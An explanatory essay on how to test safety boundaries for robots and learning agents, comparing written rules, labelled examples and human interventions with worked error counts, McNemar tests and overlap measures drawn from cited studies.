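People can specify a boundary by writing a rule, by labelling examples, or by stepping in when an agent seems about to do harm. A written rule applies to every state, even those nobody has examined, and is wrong mostly where its author didn't foresee something. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, point out that writing a complete rule requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, add that experts with a limited view of the environment can write rules that are too cautious.

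Labelling is easier because a person only has to recognize harm when it appears. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A formula for how sweets move inside a soft bag would have been extremely hard to write, so they labelled the recorded images that showed a spill. These labels mark only the failure itself. Once the arm has yanked the bag up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, so the point at which a spill becomes unavoidable has to be learned in training.

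Interventions, as in the Atari experiment, show where a person gets worried. They depend on the person's reaction time and idea of what the agent can do, and they exist only for states the agent visited.

### A rule that calls a falling bar safe

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, studied written rules that miss hazards, for example because the environment has changed or the machine is damaged. They call an unsafe state a "hidden unsafe state" if the rule labels it safe.

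Their example is a bar, 1 metre long and weighing 2 kilograms, that a controller has to keep upright by pushing it left or right with a force of 2 newtons. Suppose a designer writes the rule that the bar must stay within 30° of upright. If the push acts on the free end and the bar's weight is evenly spread, 2 newtons can hold the bar only up to a lean of about 11.5°, beyond which gravity turns it harder than the push does. A bar at rest at 20° will therefore fall whatever the controller does, but the rule classifies that state as safe because it correctly describes the failure but leaves out the states from which failure is unavoidable.

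Ro and colleagues kept the imperfect rule and added a learned "safety estimator", which uses the rule's outputs during training to find hidden unsafe states and blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. Violations while the controller was learning fell by 37%, but that figure doesn't measure how many hidden unsafe states the estimator found or how many safe states it blocked. They list as an open question how to ensure that the estimator's unsafe region covers all the truly unsafe states.

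### Why agreement with the rule isn't enough

If a tester measures a learned boundary against the 30° rule, the rule gets a perfect score by definition. The test records a false alarm when the learned boundary flags the bar at 20° as unsafe, and a correct answer when it copies the rule's mistake and classifies that state as safe. The learned boundary can at best tie with the rule, so this test can never show that it is better.

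Agreement with a rule shows whether a training method can recover a known boundary. Yifru and Baheri tested this with a method that starts from a template, such as "never go left of one line or right of another", and fills in the numbers from labelled trajectories. One task had two unknown numbers, and another had 16, the coordinates of eight hazards. The method is designed for a human expert to label the trajectories, but in the experiments a program labelled them using the true rule. The experiments therefore don't show how the learned boundary would compare with a rule written by an expert.

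The method chooses the numbers that minimize

½ · (share of safe trajectories judged unsafe + share of unsafe trajectories judged safe)

This gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, however much harm a miss does.

Human annotation has the same limitation as rules do. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) tests a model that picks, from 93 candidate safety rules, those that apply to a robot's current task and surroundings. The paper compares the model's choices on 150 new cases with choices people made by hand, and treats recall as the main measure because leaving out a rule may leave a hazard unaddressed. But the test can't record a miss for a hazard that none of the 93 rules covers.

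A fair comparison needs reference labels that come from outcomes. Without using either boundary, the tester runs each state forward, in a simulator or by exact calculation, and labels it unsafe if even the best available policy leads to harm. Where simulation isn't possible, records of real events can help. *World2Rules* (2026) takes its unsafe examples from aviation incident and crash reports and its safe ones from routine aircraft movements at airports. These labels don't depend on any existing rule, although a dangerous situation that ended well may be labelled safe because it appears among the routine movements.

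People still have to decide what counts as harm. Whether a robot will drive over a rug is a question about outcomes, but the owner decides whether it should. Outcome labels can show that a rule fails to prevent what its author wanted to prevent, but not that the author wanted the wrong thing.

### The same states, at the same miss rate

The tester should first set the learned boundary's threshold on separate data so that its miss rate matches the rule's. If the rule has an adjustable margin, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, the tester can adjust that instead. The tester then runs both boundaries on the same labelled states and compares their false alarms and coverage to see which restricts the agent less for the same protection.

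An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The researchers tested their filter, LatentSafe, and one based on the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues from 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Knocked a block over | Didn't finish the task |
|---|---|---|
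| None | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 20% | 0% |

With the critic's threshold at 0.1, the two filters differ moderately on both measures. At 0.05, they are nearly equal on safety, with 11 accidents against 10, and differ mainly in the last column. These figures are accident rates for whole runs, not miss rates, but the same principle applies.

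Suppose a tester compares a written rule with a learned boundary on 10,000 states, each from a separate episode. Outcomes show that 1,000 are unsafe and 9,000 are safe.

| | Rule | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 9,000 | 2,700 | 900 |
| Miss rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Tested states called safe | 63.1% | 81.1% |
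| Unsafe among states called safe | 1 in 631 | 1 in 676 |

The miss rates differ slightly because they were matched on one sample and measured on another. The learned boundary misses more hazards, but it looks safer in the last row because it also lets through more safe states, which lowers the proportion of unsafe states among those it classifies as safe. The tester therefore matches miss rates rather than this proportion.

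### Fourteen disagreements

To tell whether 12 misses against 10 is a real difference, the tester needs to know which hazards each boundary missed. If four of the hazards were the same, one boundary missed eight that the other caught, and the other missed six that the first caught.

| Unsafe states | Learned boundary catches | Learned boundary misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule catches | 982 | 8 |
| Rule misses | 6 | 4 |

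The exact McNemar test compares the boundaries using only the 14 states on which they disagree, because the 986 on which they agree don't help to rank them. If both had the same true miss rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6, in either direction, would be 0.79. The test therefore gives no evidence that either boundary misses more.

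The test also gives little evidence that the learned boundary and the rule miss hazards at the same rate. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 percentage points in the learned boundary's favour to 0.9 points against it, so the learned boundary could miss almost twice as many hazards as the rule. With only 14 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 12 to 2 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rates matched those observed, the tester would need about 27,000 unsafe states for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

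A designer should therefore decide before the test how many extra misses would be acceptable. The learned boundary passes if the limit is one percentage point, but if the limit is half a point, the test is too small to show whether it passes. Someone should also look at the eight hazards that only the learned boundary missed, because a scratched table and a fall down the stairs each count as one miss.

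Chance can't plausibly explain the difference in false alarms, however. If the two boundaries share 600 false alarms, the rule raises another 2,100 on its own and the learned boundary another 300, so the 2,400 disagreements split 7 to 1.

Published totals are usually not enough for this test. Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, started a simulated car from 250 states in which it could still avoid an obstacle, and used two learned safety policies to steer it. The policy given only camera images and the car's heading failed 10 times, and the one given the car's exact position failed 4 times. The paper doesn't report how many of these failures began from the same states. If all four of the second policy's failures were also among the first policy's ten, the disagreements split 6 to 0 and the p-value is 0.03. If none were, they split 10 to 4 and the p-value is 0.18.

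### Flagging when either boundary does

The designer doesn't have to choose between the two boundaries. The same counts show what happens if the system combines them.

| Call a state unsafe when | Misses | False alarms | Tested states called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rule flags it | 10 | 2,700 | 63.1% |
| the learned boundary flags it | 12 | 900 | 81.1% |
| either flags it | 4 | 3,000 | 60.0% |
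| both flag it | 18 | 600 | 84.2% |

If a state is treated as unsafe whenever either the rule or the learned boundary flags it, only the four misses they share remain. The number of extra false alarms for each miss avoided depends on which one the designer already has. Adding the learned boundary to an existing rule removes six misses and adds 300 false alarms, or 50 for each miss avoided. Adding the rule to an existing learned boundary removes eight misses and adds 2,100 false alarms, or about 260 for each miss avoided.

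The two boundaries share four misses, but they would share only about 0.1 on average (1% of 1.2% of 1,000 states) if they made their mistakes independently. Some hazards are evidently hard for both, so multiplying the two miss rates would badly overstate the protection from combining them.

The combination should also be compared with simply lowering the learned boundary's threshold until it misses only four hazards. If that produces fewer than 3,000 false alarms, the rule adds nothing on this test. The rule may still be worth keeping, because it doesn't change when retraining moves the learned boundary.

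### Measuring how much two regions overlap

If a test covers a whole region, the tester can compare areas instead of counting individual states. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, did this for boundaries that people describe in words. A person tells a home robot what to avoid, a vision-language model (a network that links text and images) finds it in the camera picture, and the system marks the corresponding floor area as off limits. Santos and colleagues compared that area with the true one in a simulator, using two measures:

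- Overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them
- Area ratio = inferred area / true area

In a living room with a workout corner, the area ratio was 0.83 when the instruction contained "floormat and weights" and 4.04 when it contained "exercise station". The vaguer wording made the model mark most of the room. In a hallway with an expensive rug, the ratio stayed fairly close to 1 for all four wordings.

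The ratio of the inferred region's area to the true region's area is enough to set limits on the errors. At a ratio of 0.83, the inferred region can cover at most 83% of the true one, so it misses at least 17%. At 4.04, the true region is about a quarter the size of the inferred one, so at most a quarter of the inferred region can be correct. But an inferred region four times the size of the true one could still miss part of it, and two regions with a ratio of exactly 1 might not overlap at all.

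The overlap can reveal this, but it counts missed area and needlessly blocked area alike. Together, the two measures determine the miss rate. With J for the overlap and A for the area ratio,

share of the true region missed = 1 − J(1 + A) / (1 + J)

If each state in the worked example counts as one unit of area, the rule has an overlap of 0.27 and an area ratio of 3.69, and the learned boundary has an overlap of 0.52 and an area ratio of 1.89. The learned boundary looks about twice as good by overlap, but the formula gives it a miss rate of 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for the rule.

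Santos and colleagues found relatively low overlaps in both homes, mainly because the system ignored anything beyond a certain distance from the robot and so left out remote parts of the forbidden area. An overlap score gives distant areas the same weight as nearby ones, but the researchers report that the omission had little effect on the robot's behaviour, which depends on what is nearby.

They also tested how the robot behaved with and without the spoken instruction. When the safety filter used only a map of physical obstacles, the robot entered the forbidden area in both homes, because a mapping system registers a mat or a rug as open floor. When the filter also used the instruction, the robot stayed out, but the filter was in control for 24% of the time in the living room and 62% in the hallway. Updating the filter took about three seconds, and when the instruction came 12 seconds into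 the drive, it was too late for the robot to avoid the area completely.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses a measure similar to the area ratio, comparing the share of recorded movements that a learned constraint allows with the share that the true constraint allows. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the true share was 77.4%, and different versions of the method allowed anything from 0% to 99.2%. The most permissive version rejected only 0.8% of the movements, while the true constraint forbade 22.6%, so it missed at least 96% of the forbidden ones. Another version allowed 68.1%, which is less than the true share, but its miss rate could still be high because the allowed movements could include all the forbidden ones. The paper therefore also reports the AUC.

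### Camera images against the true state

Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the simulated car's exact safe region on a grid. The car moves at a constant speed and must steer to avoid a round obstacle. PrivilegedSafe, the filter they used for comparison, learned from the car's true position, the true equations of motion and the correct definition of a collision. LatentSafe had to learn all of this from 2,000 recorded drives.

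The paper gives F1 scores of 0.987 for PrivilegedSafe and 0.984 for LatentSafe, with "safe" as the positive class, and concludes that the two are closely matched. Its four counts show a clearer difference:

| | PrivilegedSafe | LatentSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 2.7% |

LatentSafe had the lower F1 but missed less than a third as many unsafe states as PrivilegedSafe. Nakamura and colleagues didn't compare the two filters at the same miss rate, so this doesn't show that camera images are better than exact knowledge. LatentSafe may just be more cautious, and with a stricter threshold PrivilegedSafe might both miss fewer unsafe states and raise fewer false alarms. PrivilegedSafe was given the exact rule and physics but still missed 5% of unsafe states, because it had to learn where the dead ends begin.

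The follow-up, *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), lets a user specify what the filter should avoid by giving it an image. "Safe" seems to be the positive class here too, so the published "false-positive rates" are miss rates.

| Filter for a user-chosen constraint | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true state | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.982 |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 0.971 |
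| AnySafe without its learned similarity measure | 48.0% | 0.9% | 0.933 |

The last filter classified almost half of all unsafe states as safe. Its F1 was still 0.933 because about 78% of the states were safe, and it classified nearly all of those correctly.

AnySafe also shows that a guarantee based on people's labels doesn't cover all of a filter's errors. A calibration set defines which pictures count as showing the same failure, and Agrawal and colleagues used the conformal method to set a threshold at which the filter recognizes at least 99.5% of matching pairs. The filter still missed 8.2% of unsafe states. They point out that the guarantee covers only the similarity of the pictures. The learned estimate of whether the car can still turn away in time adds its own errors, and calibrating it directly would require correct labels for the states where it is too late to turn away.

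### When the supervisor makes the errors

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) deals with false alarms raised by people. A supervisor watches several robots and steps in when one seems about to crash. The intervention is a false alarm if the robot had already detected the obstacle and would have turned in time. The paper proposes learning where the supervisor expects a robot to turn and making the robots turn there.

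Each participant drove a simulated robot for a minute to get a feel for it, then watched robots heading for an obstacle and chose when to intervene. This produced 440 interventions. People may believe that a robot turns less sharply than it does, so McPherson and colleagues calculated a safety score for every state under many assumptions about the robot's turning ability. For each person, they looked for the assumption under which the intervention points all had similar scores, and used the average of those scores as that person's boundary.

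In the last phase, participants supervised teams of robots that used a learned, standard or conservative boundary. The robots needed help only when they failed to notice an obstacle, which happened 20% of the time. The standard boundary was calculated from the robots' true turning ability, and the conservative one used the same calculation with the obstacles doubled in size.

| Boundary | Interventions in states it calls safe, out of 440 | Needless interventions per trial |
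|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 12.54 |
| Learned from the supervisor | 220 | 7.31 |
| Conservative | 115 | 4.68 |

The learned boundary had significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard one (p = 0.03). The conservative boundary had fewer still, though not significantly fewer than the learned one, so fitting a boundary to each person had no demonstrated advantage on this measure over keeping further away from everything. The learned boundary should also have given shorter detours, and it did for 9 of 11 participants, but participants showed no preference for it.

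McPherson and colleagues didn't measure how often the learned boundary classified unsafe states as safe. They assumed that supervisors always step in before it is too late, and excluded anyone whose fitted boundary was less strict than the true one. That assumption is doubtful because 43 of the 440 interventions (about 10%) came after the robot had crossed the standard boundary, past which it can no longer avoid the obstacle. These interventions were late even though the supervisors were watching for this hazard, so a boundary trained to imitate their timing would need an extra margin.

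### Mapping where the boundaries differ

Two boundaries with the same error rates can be wrong in different places. If the state has two or three variables, the tester can draw both boundaries on one plot. With more variables, the tester needs to plot several slices, holding the remaining variables fixed in each.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is worth comparing a learned boundary with one specified by people. Fifteen volunteers taught a simulated drone to fly through a narrow gate by pressing keys for directions such as up or down. The algorithm starts with a large set of possible constraints. After each correction, it discards the constraints that are inconsistent with it and continues with one from the middle of the remaining set. If the constraint has r adjustable numbers, each correction removes at least 1/r of the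 set. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, the algorithm needed about 12 computer-generated corrections to recover the true constraint, which had two adjustable numbers.

The volunteers succeeded in 89.3% of trials, with an average of 15.7 corrections. A trial counted as a success when the drone passed through the gate and reached its targets six times in a row. But when Xie and colleagues drew the average learned boundary over the outline of the gate, it matched only the top edge, even though the bottom edge was just as solid. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone always approached while climbing, and people mostly corrected it near the top.

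The study measured success and the number of corrections, neither of which could reveal this gap unless the targets moved. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate, and suggest including lower targets in training. An outcome test that started the drone from all sides would have recorded the gap as misses. A written rule based on the gate's measurements would have covered all four edges, if somebody knew those measurements.

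A map can also show where false alarms occur, including whether they fall on one side. Nakamura and colleagues trained a version of LatentSafe on drives in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter flagged states from which the car could have escaped by turning right, because it had no examples of right turns. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) maps the labels that different methods give to the states of a pendulum. One method treats the outer edge of the recorded safe states as unsafe, but its algorithm also wrongly identified states near the centre of the safe region as edge points and labelled them unsafe.

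A tester can use the type of error a written rule makes to decide how to repair it. *AutoSpec* (2026) automates this for rules that restrain language-model agents. It replays labelled records of an agent's actions, broadens a rule that missed an unsafe record, and narrows one that flagged a safe record. In the worked example, the six hazards that only the learned boundary caught show where to broaden the rule, and the 2,100 false alarms that only the rule raised show where to narrow it. The repaired rule then needs to be tested on new states.
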